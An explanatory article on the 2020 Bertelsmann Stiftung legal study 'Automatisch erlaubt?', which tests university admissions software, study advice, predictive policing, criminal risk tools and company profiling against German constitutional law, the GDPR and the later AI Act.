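# "Automatisch erlaubt?" (2020): five uses of algorithms tested against German and EU law

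## The study, its publisher and the law it applied

*Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically permitted?") is an 89-page legal study published in January 2020 by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation in Gütersloh. In it, Mario Martini, Jonas Botta, David Nink and Michael Kolain ask whether German and European Union law would permit five uses of algorithmic systems in Germany. An algorithmic system is software that sorts, scores or decides about people or places, using either fixed rules or patterns learned from data. Most of the examples come from France and the United States, where they had already attracted public attention. The first four uses concern public bodies, and the fifth concerns private companies.

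| Use | Model system | Verdict as of January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| University admissions | Parcoursup, France's national admissions platform | Permitted in principle. The legislature must set the criteria, and a fully automated decision needs a statute that expressly allows it. |
| Study advice | eAdvisor, Arizona State University | Permitted where state university law leaves room for it, but universities may not combine student data without limit. |
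| Predictive policing | Burglary forecasts in Germany; Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Forecasts about places are generally permitted. Risk scores for citizens on the Chicago pattern are not. |
| Criminal courts | COMPAS, a US system that predicts reoffending | Permitted only as support for a judge, without binding effect in law or in practice, and only if the system is transparent. |
| Company analysis of social networks | No single system | Permitted with clear consent, for data that users have evidently made public themselves, or where the company's interest outweighs theirs. |

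"Automatisch erlaubt?" rejects only the Chicago list outright. Its other answers all have conditions, most of which come from a few constitutional and data protection rules.

### Authors and readers

Martini wrote the two university chapters with Botta, the police chapter with Nink and the chapter on social networks with Kolain. The chapter on criminal courts falls in the field of Nink's doctoral thesis, *Justiz und Algorithmen* ("Justice and Algorithms"), which he was about to publish.

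At the time, Martini held a chair in public law at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer and sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. In 2019 he had published *Blackbox Algorithmus*, a monograph on regulating artificial intelligence, with contributions from Kolain. The study reuses several of the book's arguments, including those on opaque software, systems that develop their own criteria, and access to program code.

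"Automatisch erlaubt?" addresses readers without legal training. Martini explains in the introduction that scholarship on algorithms has to reach the wider public, so the chapters spell out points that a lawyer would take for granted and leave out some of the depth and references of a specialist publication. This makes the study easy to follow, but a lay reader cannot easily tell settled law from the position of one group of scholars. On contested readings of data protection law, the study often cites Martini's own work, including his commentary on the rule about automated decisions.

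The foundation released the text under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0) to make debate about the findings easier. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the text with attribution and on the same terms.

### The project "Ethik der Algorithmen"

The study is number 11 in "Impulse Algorithmenethik", a series from a Bertelsmann Stiftung project on how algorithmic decisions affect society. The series opened in 2017 with a collection of international cases by Konrad Lischka and Anita Klingel. Papers followed on social participation, public discourse and the sources of error in automated decisions. In number 5, Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz examined how much the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could do about automated decision systems. Later numbers collected possible solutions, compared catalogues of quality criteria and drew lessons from professional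 ethics, and two of them reported surveys of what Germans and Europeans know and think about algorithms. Unlike Dreyer and Schulz, who started from the GDPR, Martini and his co-authors started from particular systems and applied every relevant layer of law to each.

Carla Hustedt, who led the project, and Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a programme director at the foundation, write in the foreword that debate about the ethics of algorithms rarely does without cautionary examples from the United States or China. They grant that such examples can help a society picture a different, European way, but they would rather the debate focus on gaps in the law than on scenarios that existing law already rules out. The study also had a political occasion, because Ursula von der Leyen had announced new rules for her first hundred days as President of the European Commission. Hustedt and Müller-Eiselt wanted regulation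 to begin with an account of what the law already limits.

As well as restrictions, "Automatisch erlaubt?" favours amending laws that block useful software, such as the rules in some German states that reserve study advice for professors. It singles out one problem in nearly all five cases, the unclear legal position of decisions that a machine prepares and a human makes.

The phrase "excluded from the start" is stronger than the chapters support. A German legislature could authorise fully automated university admissions by statute, and a student's explicit consent can lift the ban on automated decisions in study advice. The law mostly prevents foreign systems from being imported unchanged. The foreword concludes, more accurately, that US systems that rely on personal data and make decisions on their own cannot simply be moved to Germany.

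Some of the project's output now appears on the website of reframe[Tech], a later Bertelsmann project on algorithms and the common good. Its English publication list, *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, contains reports from the old series and a 2023 study on digital discourse. The list includes Dreyer and Schulz's report on the GDPR but not *Automatisch erlaubt?*.

### Constitution, EU law and state law

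German universities and police forces must follow state, federal and EU law. Within Germany, the constitution, called the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*), overrides all other law, and federal statutes override those of the sixteen states. Where an EU regulation governs a matter, German authorities must apply it even if a German statute conflicts with it. The states are mainly responsible for universities and for preventing crime, while criminal prosecution is in principle a federal matter. The legal answer to some questions, including those about study advice, therefore differs from state to state.

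The GDPR has applied directly in all member states since 25 May 2018 and is meant, in principle, to regulate the handling of personal data completely. Martini and colleagues infer that Germany has little freedom to write its own rules for algorithmic systems that use such data. But the regulation leaves openings for national law, above all where a public body carries out a public task. A separate 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR to the work of police and prosecutors, and national legislatures have to turn it into national law.

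The most important constitutional right for personal data is informational self-determination, the right to decide in principle how one's personal data are disclosed and used. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it from the protection of personality and human dignity in its 1983 judgment on the national census. The state may limit the right only on the basis of a statute, and the intrusion must be proportionate to its purpose. The Chicago list fails the proportionality requirement. Following the census judgment, "Automatisch erlaubt?" concludes that a public body may never record a person's life in full, however useful the result might be.

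### The basic rules of the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes data under a pseudonym, which someone with the key can still trace to a person, but not anonymous data. A person is identifiable if someone could realistically identify them with reasonable effort, so a map of burglary risks is usually outside the regulation but could come within it if its areas were as small as single houses.

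Processing personal data is unlawful unless it has a legal basis. German lawyers call this a ban with the reservation of permission. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six such bases, and the study mostly applies three of them.

- **Consent** must be informed, specific and free, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Towards a public authority its freedom is doubtful, because the two sides are not equally powerful. A university can reduce the doubt by making a service optional and attaching no disadvantage to a refusal.
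- **A public task** is the usual ground for authorities. It does not work by itself, since EU or national law must first lay down the task and the power to process data for it.
- **A legitimate interest** can justify processing by companies if the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which include data about ethnic origin, political opinion, religion and health. Article 9 generally forbids processing them, with exceptions such as explicit consent, a substantial public interest recognised in law, and data that the person has manifestly made public. Ordinary data can become sensitive through their use. For example, software that infers a person's faith from their name and address is processing data about religion.

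Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation that has lawfully collected data for one purpose may not freely use them for another. If the new purpose is incompatible with the original one, the organisation needs the person's consent or a law that specifically permits the change. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose. Article 5 also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. These principles particularly constrain systems whose accuracy depends on combining as many sources as possible.

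### Article 22 on automated decisions

Article 22 is the only provision of the GDPR written specifically for decisions by machines. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict aspects of a person. Martini and colleagues read this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

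The second paragraph allows three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, the third paragraph gives the person at least the right to demand human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by statute, the article leaves the safeguards to the legislature, but the authors expect such a statute to offer human review and a hearing as well. Citing the regulation's preamble, they add that the mathematical or statistical methods must be suitable for the task. A fourth paragraph allows automated decisions based on sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

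Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if software rejects an applicant and no official has any real influence on the result. If the same software ranks the applicants and an official then decides, neither Article 22 nor the duty under Article 13 to disclose the logic of an automated decision applies. The authors regard the thin rules for this kind of decision support as the GDPR's main gap.

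The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and loosen purpose limitation by widening the research privilege. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that this position would expressly let developers and operators of AI systems rely on legitimate interest, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The rules of 2018 remain in force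 until the institutions agree.

### The AI Act

The study predates the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act bans certain practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems and requires transparency for some others. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stand-alone group includes AI in education and law enforcement, according to the National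 Law Review, so it is directly relevant to the study's public-sector cases. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026. A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems already in service when the postponed duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

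## University admissions and study advice

The first two cases in "Automatisch erlaubt?" concern universities: how they distribute scarce places, and how they keep students from dropping out.

### France's two admissions platforms

France assigns most first-year places through a national platform, which from 2009 to 2017 was Admission Post-Bac (APB). Applicants ranked the programmes they wanted, programmes ranked the applicants, and an algorithm matched them in three rounds. According to *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025), the method failed partly because competitive bachelor's programmes could see how high an applicant had ranked them and select on that basis. This made it risky to rank programmes honestly, because an applicant who put a programme third could lose the place to a weaker applicant who put it first. In 2017, 92 bachelor's programmes resorted to drawing lots.

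Martini and colleagues concentrate on another defect, APB's use of applicants' home addresses. At the leading universities, most of which are in Paris, this favoured pupils from the city's wealthy central districts over those from the suburbs or the southern coast. The full extent of the unequal treatment emerged only through long litigation. In 2017 the French data protection authority also objected that the government had not told applicants about the algorithm or who could see their data.

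Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. Mathieu (2018), in *College admission in practice*, put its scale that year at more than 800,000 applicants and 10,000 programmes. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist, worked on the platform with Hugo Gimbert. The procedure has four steps, which France's higher education ministry describes in the Ministère de l'enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021):

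1. Applicants submit their wishes without ranking them.
2. A commission at each programme examines the applications and normally ranks them.
3. An algorithm turns this ranking into a call order, moving some applicants up to meet quotas set by the regional education authorities.
4. Every day the platform sends out offers in the call order. Applicants must answer by a deadline, but they can later give up an accepted place for a better one.

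One quota sets a minimum share of offers for pupils with a state scholarship. The algorithm fills the call order one position at a time. It picks the best-ranked applicant overall, unless that would push the share of scholarship holders below the minimum, in which case it picks the best-ranked scholarship holder not yet placed. If the minimum is 25 per cent and few scholarship holders rank near the top, they receive positions one, five and nine. The quota guarantees a share of offers but not of enrolments, because applicants may decline.

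Programmes can also make more offers than they have places, to allow for refusals. If a programme has capacity *C*, an overbooking factor *f* and *A* offers that are accepted or awaiting an answer, it sends *f* × *C* − *A* new offers. With 100 places, a factor of 1.1 and 90 current offers, it sends 20.

Home address still affects university admission in France, because the authorities cap the share of applicants from outside the local education district for oversubscribed non-selective programmes. Martini and colleagues write that the admissions platform Parcoursup was supposed to end the discrimination of its predecessor, APB, and they criticise Parcoursup mainly for its lack of openness. They do not mention the cap, although it resembles a practice that German courts have rejected.

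### Gale-Shapley matching

According to Martini and colleagues, both Parcoursup and the German admissions system rest on the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It produces a stable matching, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to their current matches. Mathieu (2022), in *Algorithmes et transformation des processus des administrations*, explains it as a daily routine. In the morning, each programme offers its open places to the next applicants on its list. At noon, each applicant provisionally keeps the best offer and refuses the others. In the evening, the programmes cross off the applicants who refused. When a day passes with no new offers or refusals, the provisional acceptances become final.

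Suppose medicine, law and physics have one place each. Medicine and law rank Anna first, Ben second and Clara third, while physics ranks Ben first, Clara second and Anna third. Anna and Ben prefer medicine, then law, then physics. Clara prefers law, then medicine, then physics.

| Day | New offers | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine and law to Anna, physics to Ben | Anna keeps medicine and refuses law. Ben keeps physics. |
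| 2 | Law to Ben | Ben keeps law and gives up physics. |
| 3 | Physics to Clara | Clara keeps physics. |
| 4 | None | All three acceptances become final. |

Ben would rather study medicine, but the medicine programme ranked Anna above him. Clara would rather study either of the other subjects, but both programmes admitted someone they ranked above her. The result is therefore stable.

The result can depend on which side makes the offers. If Anna prefers law and Ben prefers medicine, but the law programme prefers Ben and the medicine programme prefers Anna, both applicants get their second choice when the programmes make the offers. They both get their first choice when applicants propose instead. Both matchings are stable. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) reports that New York chose the version in which applicants propose when it reformed high school admissions in 2004.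 In Parcoursup, the programmes make the offers.

The French ministry's 2021 document does not mention the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which Mathieu names as the basis of Parcoursup. She points out that the algorithm was designed for a fixed set of participants. Parcoursup's applicants can leave midway, and each wave of departures starts the procedure again. Under the 2021 rules, most applicants also chose between offers themselves as each one arrived. Those who opted for the automatic responder ranked their remaining wishes, and the software accepted the best offer and dropped the wishes ranked below it.

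France has since made some ranking compulsory. Between 5 and 8 June 2026, applicants had to rank the applications for which they were still on a waiting list, according to Parcoursup's *Classer ses vœux en attente* (2026). An offer for one of these applications deletes all those ranked below it, as a worked example shows (Parcoursup, 2026), though the applicant may still refuse the offer. The study is therefore right about the principle behind Parcoursup, but it leaves out that the platform does not compute a single result from two complete sets of rankings.

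### The German system after the 2017 ruling

German applicants have a constitutional right to a fair share of existing university places, but not to a place in the subject and city of their choice. The criteria for distributing places must be objectively appropriate and reasonable for the individual. This right follows from the freedom to choose an occupation, the principle of equality and the principle of the welfare state. The Federal Constitutional Court set clear standards for distributing places as early as 1972.

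In December 2017 the court found that the rules for medicine partly violated this right, as it announced in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legal provisions of the Federation and the Laender relating to university admissions* (2017). It gave legislatures until 31 December 2019 to replace them, according to a paper of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. The states responded with a new treaty in 2019. For subjects such as medicine and pharmacy, it divides the places into three main quotas:

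- 30 per cent go to the applicants with the best grades in the Abitur, the school-leaving examination.
- 10 per cent depend on criteria other than school grades, such as aptitude tests or interviews.
- 60 per cent are for the universities' own selection procedures, which must use both the Abitur result and other criteria from the treaty.

Some places go in advance to certain groups, including hardship cases, future army doctors and applicants who commit to rural practice. Waiting time no longer counts. The Foundation for University Admissions, a body created by the states, runs this central procedure. It also offers universities a matching service for other subjects with limited places, such as law or psychology. According to the Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Gesetz zu dem Staatsvertrag über die Hochschulzulassung* (2019), the treaty brings the restricted places into one online application procedure.

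### Who may choose the criteria

Martini and colleagues see no constitutional objection to central matching by software as such. They argue that it avoids careless mistakes and bribery, and cite more than 25 million US dollars in bribes for places at elite American universities. But they say parliament must take the essential decisions about access to higher education, so it has to set out a list of admission criteria by statute. Universities have some discretion within that list, but they may not invent their own criteria, and a private firm that writes the software certainly may not.

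Even parliament may not choose admission criteria freely. The courts have rejected quotas for a state's own school-leavers, because every German has the same civic rights in every state. "Automatisch erlaubt?" also rules out selection by financial means, even preferential treatment for students who receive state aid, because financial means have no factual connection with access to education.

By this reasoning, Germany could not adopt either the French cap on outsiders or the scholarship quota. The case against the cap is strong, but the case against the quota is weaker because the quota is meant to widen access. The chapter rejects such preferences in a few sentences without weighing that purpose.

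"Automatisch erlaubt?" lists criteria tied to gender in its summary, alongside those tied to residence, as examples of unjustified disadvantage, but the chapter supports only a narrower claim about gender. Berlin had introduced a gender quota in section 8a of its University Admissions Act, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in the 2017 judgment. According to the chapter, the court did not treat the under-representation of one sex as an impermissible criterion in itself. Berlin's rule failed because federal law already settled how to choose between applicants of equal rank. The judgment is consistent with this explanation, since the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) assessed section 8a under Article 31 of the Basic Law, which gives federal law priority over state law. A state therefore cannot introduce such a quota alone. The federal legislature could try, but its quota would still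 have to satisfy the constitution's guarantees of equality, and the chapter does not examine whether it would.

### Full automation and learning systems

Software already narrows the pool of applicants in the first step of the central admissions procedure. State parliaments could allow full automation by passing the statute that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. Martini and colleagues say this requirement now applies even to a simple grade cut-off. Before the GDPR, the ban on automated decisions covered only those that assessed aspects of someone's personality, so plain if-then rules were exempt.

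A statute would not be enough for a system that learns its own criteria. Universities might want such a system because it could find signs of success that nobody had thought of. With data from LinkedIn or Facebook, it might predict which medical students would later work in the countryside. But it might also link certain places to higher dropout rates and start rejecting applicants by address without anyone noticing. Parental wealth could enter the decision in the same way. In both cases, a proxy variable would bring back a criterion that the constitution forbids and that parliament would never have approved.

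"Automatisch erlaubt?" considers spot checks of individual decisions insufficient. It requires the state to regularly test the whole system with artificial data, perhaps with invented applicants who differ only in their address. Until a learning system can effectively exclude forbidden criteria, only software with fixed rules may distribute places.

Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but they can be just as unfair. APB used home addresses as a built-in criterion, and the full effects became known only through litigation. Requiring fixed rules therefore protects applicants only if someone can read the rules.

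Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies AI that determines admission to educational institutions, or assigns people to them, as high-risk. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, an admissions system that uses machine learning will need safeguards such as data checks, documentation and human oversight. Ordinary Gale-Shapley matching probably falls outside the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. Complying with the Act would not settle whether a system is constitutional, since it could still use criteria that parliament never chose.

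### Disclosure in Germany and France

Applicants must be able to understand a state decision that shapes their lives, so that they can check whether it follows the law and challenge it in court. Martini and colleagues concede that openness also encourages applicants to apply tactically. Under the old German rules, a clever choice of preferred cities sometimes got applicants into medicine faster than good grades did. Martini and colleagues still conclude that the state must in principle disclose how the system works.

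The GDPR requires a plain explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision, but not disclosure of the algorithm itself. Freedom-of-information law can also cover the program code, because code held by an authority counts as official information. Under the federal act, however, a private software company can veto disclosure of its code as a trade secret. Requests to universities usually fall under state law, and some states protect trade secrets less strictly. Thuringia, for instance, weighs the public interest in the information against the company's interest in secrecy. An applicant's chance of seeing the code could therefore depend on the state and on who wrote the software.

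France published its national code, and the 2019 version of the presentation by the Ministère de l'enseignement supérieur already included a description of the algorithms alongside the code. "Automatisch erlaubt?" is therefore inaccurate when it calls the code useless to lay people because it came without explanation. With better grounds, a member of the Assemblée nationale complained in a written question that the code relied on unpublished local algorithms and that nobody could use it without documentation of the data model.

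Some universities use local algorithms to rank applicants. In 2019 a court in Guadeloupe ordered the Université des Antilles to disclose its criteria, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order. A national students' union then challenged the underlying law. The Constitutional Council ruled on the challenge in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, three months after the study appeared.

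The Council upheld the law because secrecy protects the independence of the commissions that review applications. It also found that the procedure was not fully automated, because universities need not use algorithms for the review and those that do may not base a decision on an algorithm alone. As a condition, every institution must publish a report after each admissions round stating the criteria it applied and how far it used algorithms. The government later told the Assemblée nationale that each programme has to produce such a report.

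The ruling partly remedies the opacity of Parcoursup, which the study describes as largely a black box. Outsiders can now learn the criteria afterwards, and rejected applicants can ask for the reasons in their own case. Applicants still cannot see the detailed local method before they apply, only the general criteria and the skills a programme expects. The finding about human review also matters for a German version of Parcoursup, because the ranking would fall outside Article 22 if a commission genuinely decided on it.

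### eAdvisor and the student-card research

Nearly one in three bachelor's students in Germany drops out, and almost 40 per cent do in the natural sciences. Difficulty organising their studies is a major reason. Only 48 per cent of those who drop out manage to organise their studies independently, compared with 81 per cent of those who graduate. Advisers say they lack resources, and the students who most need their help do not use it noticeably more than others.

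Arizona State University's eAdvisor software is meant to provide study advice on a large scale. It helps new students choose a major, then recommends courses based on their own records and the experience of earlier students. It refers students who miss or fail required courses to a human adviser and blocks those who ignore its recommendations from registering for further courses.

According to Martini and colleagues, such advising programmes also use many other sources, including campus police records, student housing files and financial information. They treat a merit scholarship as a good sign and a job unrelated to the degree as a bad one. Some programmes record when students log in to the campus wireless network to measure how much time they spend on campus.

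The claimed accuracy of up to 90 per cent also refers to advising programmes generally, not specifically to eAdvisor. "Automatisch erlaubt?" takes the figure from a 2015 text by Jörg Dräger and Ralph Müller-Eiselt, who is one of the two signatories of the study's foreword. The figure means little without a comparison, because at the German dropout rate a program that predicted success for every student would be right about two thirds of the time.

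*Automatisch erlaubt?* names the wrong university in one of the chapter's examples. It says that Arizona State analyses data from the CatCard, a student card that opens buildings and pays for lunch. The research took place at the University of Arizona, under Sudha Ram, according to Blue's *Researcher Looks at 'Digital Traces' to Help Students* (2018). Ram used the times and places of card use to reconstruct students' routines and social contacts. About 12 weeks of anonymous data allowed her to predict dropouts with 85 per cent accuracy, according to Tech Launch Arizona (2018), the university's technology transfer office. The university did not tell students that it recorded their card use, according to *Student ID Card Research Raises Privacy Concerns* (2018) by AZPM, the local public broadcaster.

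The mix-up does not affect the legal argument, which the research illustrates well. Anonymous data can show that certain habits precede dropping out. But to help a particular student, the university must know whose habits they are, and the GDPR applies once it does.

### What a German university would need

The first limits on using software to advise students come from state university law. Berlin and Brandenburg allow only professors to advise students on their course of study, assisted in Berlin by at least one student employee. Other states make advice part of the professors' duties without excluding anyone else, so universities there could use software, though some might have to amend their own statutes.

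The university also needs a legal basis for processing the data. Consent is one possibility, but students must give it actively, for example by ticking a box. Using the program is not enough. Consent is not freely given if the university admits students to a course only when they agree to the analysis. Students can also withdraw their consent, which makes it less suitable for a system that works best when it covers everyone.

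A statute is a more reliable legal basis. Bremen and Hesse expressly allow universities to process data for study advice, and in other states a general clause in the data protection act may be enough. Students could then object only for reasons arising from their particular situation, such as security concerns after a cyberattack on the university.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data. A program that records how often a student reported sick for examinations processes health data. Martini and colleagues do not regard study advice as a substantial public interest that could justify a law permitting this. In practice, the university therefore needs the student's explicit consent.

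Purpose limitation is the greatest obstacle to copying the American model. Students give data to the housing office to get a room and to the student aid office to get money, and the university may not use either for a dropout forecast without consent or a specific law. Records of former students must be anonymous, because the comparison does not require their identity. Research on dropping out benefits from the GDPR's research privilege, but advice to individual students counts as teaching and does not. A German project like Ram's could therefore be lawful as research and still need a new legal basis before advisers used its predictions.

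### The course lock

If software labels a student "off track" and automatically blocks registration until the student has seen an adviser, it violates Article 22 of the GDPR unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The block may also violate the student's freedom to choose an occupation.

Several German states already let universities make an advice session compulsory, and in Berlin, Brandenburg and Hamburg a student who fails to attend can, in extreme cases, lose their place. Article 22 concerns whether a person or an algorithm makes that decision, rather than the consequence itself.

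A university can therefore avoid the article by making the software advisory. The program flags a student, and a human adviser reviews the case and decides whether to require a meeting. The general rules on consent, sensitive data and purpose limitation still apply. So does the ban on recording a person's life in full, although the authors doubt that an advising program could go that far. The law exempts universities from fines as public bodies, but students can sue for damages if a university breaks the rules.

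The same change would probably not exempt the software from the AI Act. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a person's learning. Software that learns from past students' results and recommends courses based on a student's grades may well fall under this entry, even if a human makes the final decision. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare human assessments, but not tools that profile people.

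German universities had begun to develop their own tools by 2020. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had built a program similar to the American ones, and the Technical University of Dresden asked students for written consent to its advising program, "PASST?!". Martini and colleagues favour such tools as an additional service that is always available and frees advisers for personal conversations. They also warn that, even with students' consent, recommendations based on the paths of earlier students may discourage the detours that the German ideal of university education, associated with Wilhelm von Humboldt, regards as part of learning.

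## Profiling by the police and by companies

Police forces use algorithms to predict crime, and companies use them to predict what customers will buy or whether they will repay a loan. The methods are similar to those university advice programs use to predict which students will drop out. In both policing and business, the legality of the analysis depends on whether it concerns identifiable people and, if so, on what those people have done, such as committing an offence or publishing a post.

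### Burglary forecasts

Predictive policing uses data analysis to estimate where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to be involved. In 2020 German police used such software mainly against burglary and car theft. Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia had adopted it permanently, and other states were testing it.

The forecasts rely on the near-repeat hypothesis that some crimes briefly make similar crimes nearby more likely. A professional burglar who has found an easy and profitable street may soon return to it. Martini and colleagues consider the hypothesis well supported for professional home burglaries.

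The best-known German systems are PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) and SKALA, which the state criminal police of North Rhine-Westphalia developed. Such software needs prompt data on where and when a burglary happened, what the burglar took, what it was worth and how he got in. It uses past cases to calculate where further burglaries are significantly more likely than usual and marks those areas on a map, so that the police can patrol there. SKALA also uses data on geography, infrastructure, purchasing power and the make-up of the population. Simple decision trees, in which a series of questions leads to an estimate, are usually enough, because people supply the theory behind the forecasts. HunchLab, a system in Philadelphia, instead uses machine learning to find patterns without a fixed theory, which makes its forecasts harder to check.

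The German forecasts mostly fall outside data protection law because they concern offences and places. A forecast for an area as small as a single house would be covered, but German forces deliberately avoid forecasts for single plots. SKALA does not use burglary victims' names and addresses. The police may store these details but may not feed them into SKALA, because the forecast does not need them.

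A forecast alone never entitles an officer to check someone's identity, order them to leave or monitor their phone. Police law allows such measures only if there is a danger, and criminal procedure only if there is a suspicion. Both must rest on facts about the particular case, so a raised probability of crime across a whole district does not count as either a danger or a suspicion. The officer must assess the situation independently and needs a statutory power for any measure taken.

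This protection has a gap because police laws already allow identity checks without individual suspicion in high-crime areas. If the police send more patrols to such an area because of a forecast, its residents will face more checks. The checks may uncover more offences, which then raise the next forecast. Martini and colleagues mention this feedback loop, and the danger of overpolicing poor or minority districts, only in a footnote. The loop is probably weak for burglary, since victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. It would be stronger for drug offences, which the police mostly discover themselves.

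It is uncertain whether the forecasts prevent burglaries. Bavaria's interior ministry reported almost 9 per cent fewer home burglaries in 2015, but it credited targeted checks and cooperation between states as well as PRECOBS. A Max Planck Institute evaluation in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart found a moderate effect at most. Numbers can also fall by chance, or because burglars move to districts that the software does not mark. According to *Vor die Lage kommen*, a paper on the German systems by the think tank interface, it is hardly possible to prove that the systems prevent crime, although they have other benefits.

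### Risk scores for individuals

Weak evidence matters more when the software scores people. The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, or heat list, contained nearly 400,000 people, more than a seventh of the city's population. It included everyone the police had ever taken into custody or fingerprinted, and reportedly some people with no record. From 2013, an algorithm scored each person daily from 1 to 500 on their risk of being involved in violence, especially a shooting. The score did not distinguish likely offenders from likely victims. The police could put people with high scores under special surveillance or visit them at home to warn them.

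Martini and colleagues quote a 2016 evaluation by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, who found that the pilot project did not appear to have reduced gun violence. They also cite a New York Times analysis, which found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 per cent of gun crimes in 2016. If the true share was close to 20 per cent, the scores identified a group at very high risk, but the police still had no proven way of using them to prevent shootings.

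The Chicago police had already stopped using the list when the study appeared. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that its use had ended in November 2019, and criticised its unreliable scores and the possible disadvantages for people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

Swiss authorities use DyRiAS (short for "dynamic risk analysis system"), a German program that estimates, for example, how likely a man is to seriously injure or kill his partner. Two out of three people it flags are flagged wrongly. Such a rate is hard to avoid when the predicted act is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 men will commit serious violence. A program that recognises 90 of them and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others produces 90 correct warnings and 198 false ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a warning leads to, since a conversation is easier to justify than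 surveillance.

Germany also used personal risk scores, with the Federal Criminal Police Office using Radar-iTE to assess how dangerous Islamist suspects were. The study's summary is therefore too narrow in limiting German predictive policing to burglary.

### Why the Chicago list would be unlawful

German law does not forbid risk lists altogether. The state has a duty to protect life, and preventing a murder can justify a much deeper intrusion than preventing shoplifting. The intrusion must still be proportionate to the expected benefit.

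Martini and colleagues argue that the police do not need personal data, and so may not process them, until there is good evidence that these data produce the decisive results. They also object that the Chicago list included people who had given the police no reason to record them. They compare the list to the German dragnet search, in which the police match large databases against a profile. That method caught too many innocent people for too little result, and the Constitutional Court strictly limited its use. Informational self-determination and human dignity also rule out comprehensive profiles of the population. A more accurate system would answer the objection about evidence, but it would not justify recording people without cause.

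"Automatisch erlaubt?" concludes that personal risk scores are lawful, if at all, only within narrow limits and for serious crimes. They would also need a precise statute, which no German state had in 2020. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia had allowed their police to act earlier, at the stage of "impending danger", but even these rules did not cover such scores. The EU directive on police data also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

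To be lawful, a system would have to be transparent about both how it works and how good its results are. The police would have to explain its tasks and essential workings, so that people can defend their rights and judges can review what the police do. This does not usually require disclosing the source code. Outsiders would also have to be able to check the quality of the forecasts, through published test reports and technical access for supervisory authorities. North Rhine-Westphalia published its evaluation of SKALA in full, while Chicago never completely explained who was on its list and why. "Automatisch erlaubt?" derives the demand for transparency mainly from the rule of law, because the directive's basic principles, unlike those of the GDPR, do not expressly include it.

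### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

Three years later the Constitutional Court ruled on software that links separate police databases and searches them together. Hesse had been the first state to buy such a program, Gotham, from the US company Palantir (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Its police used the resulting platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year.

In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court found these laws unconstitutional. Both allowed the police to analyse data to prevent crimes without requiring an "identifiable danger", meaning facts that already point to a particular kind of harm. The court declared Hamburg's rule void but allowed Hesse's to remain in force, with restrictions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

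Purpose limitation applies to such analysis because the police reuse data that they collected for other purposes. The software can also generate new knowledge about a person, sometimes close to a full profile. The court treated this as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. The requirements depend on which data and methods the statute permits.

| What the statute permits | What it must protect | When the police may act |
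|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as analysis of unlimited data by any method | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | Only if there is an identifiable danger |
| Less serious intrusion | Interests of at least considerable weight | If there is an identifiable danger |
| Less serious intrusion | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly earlier |
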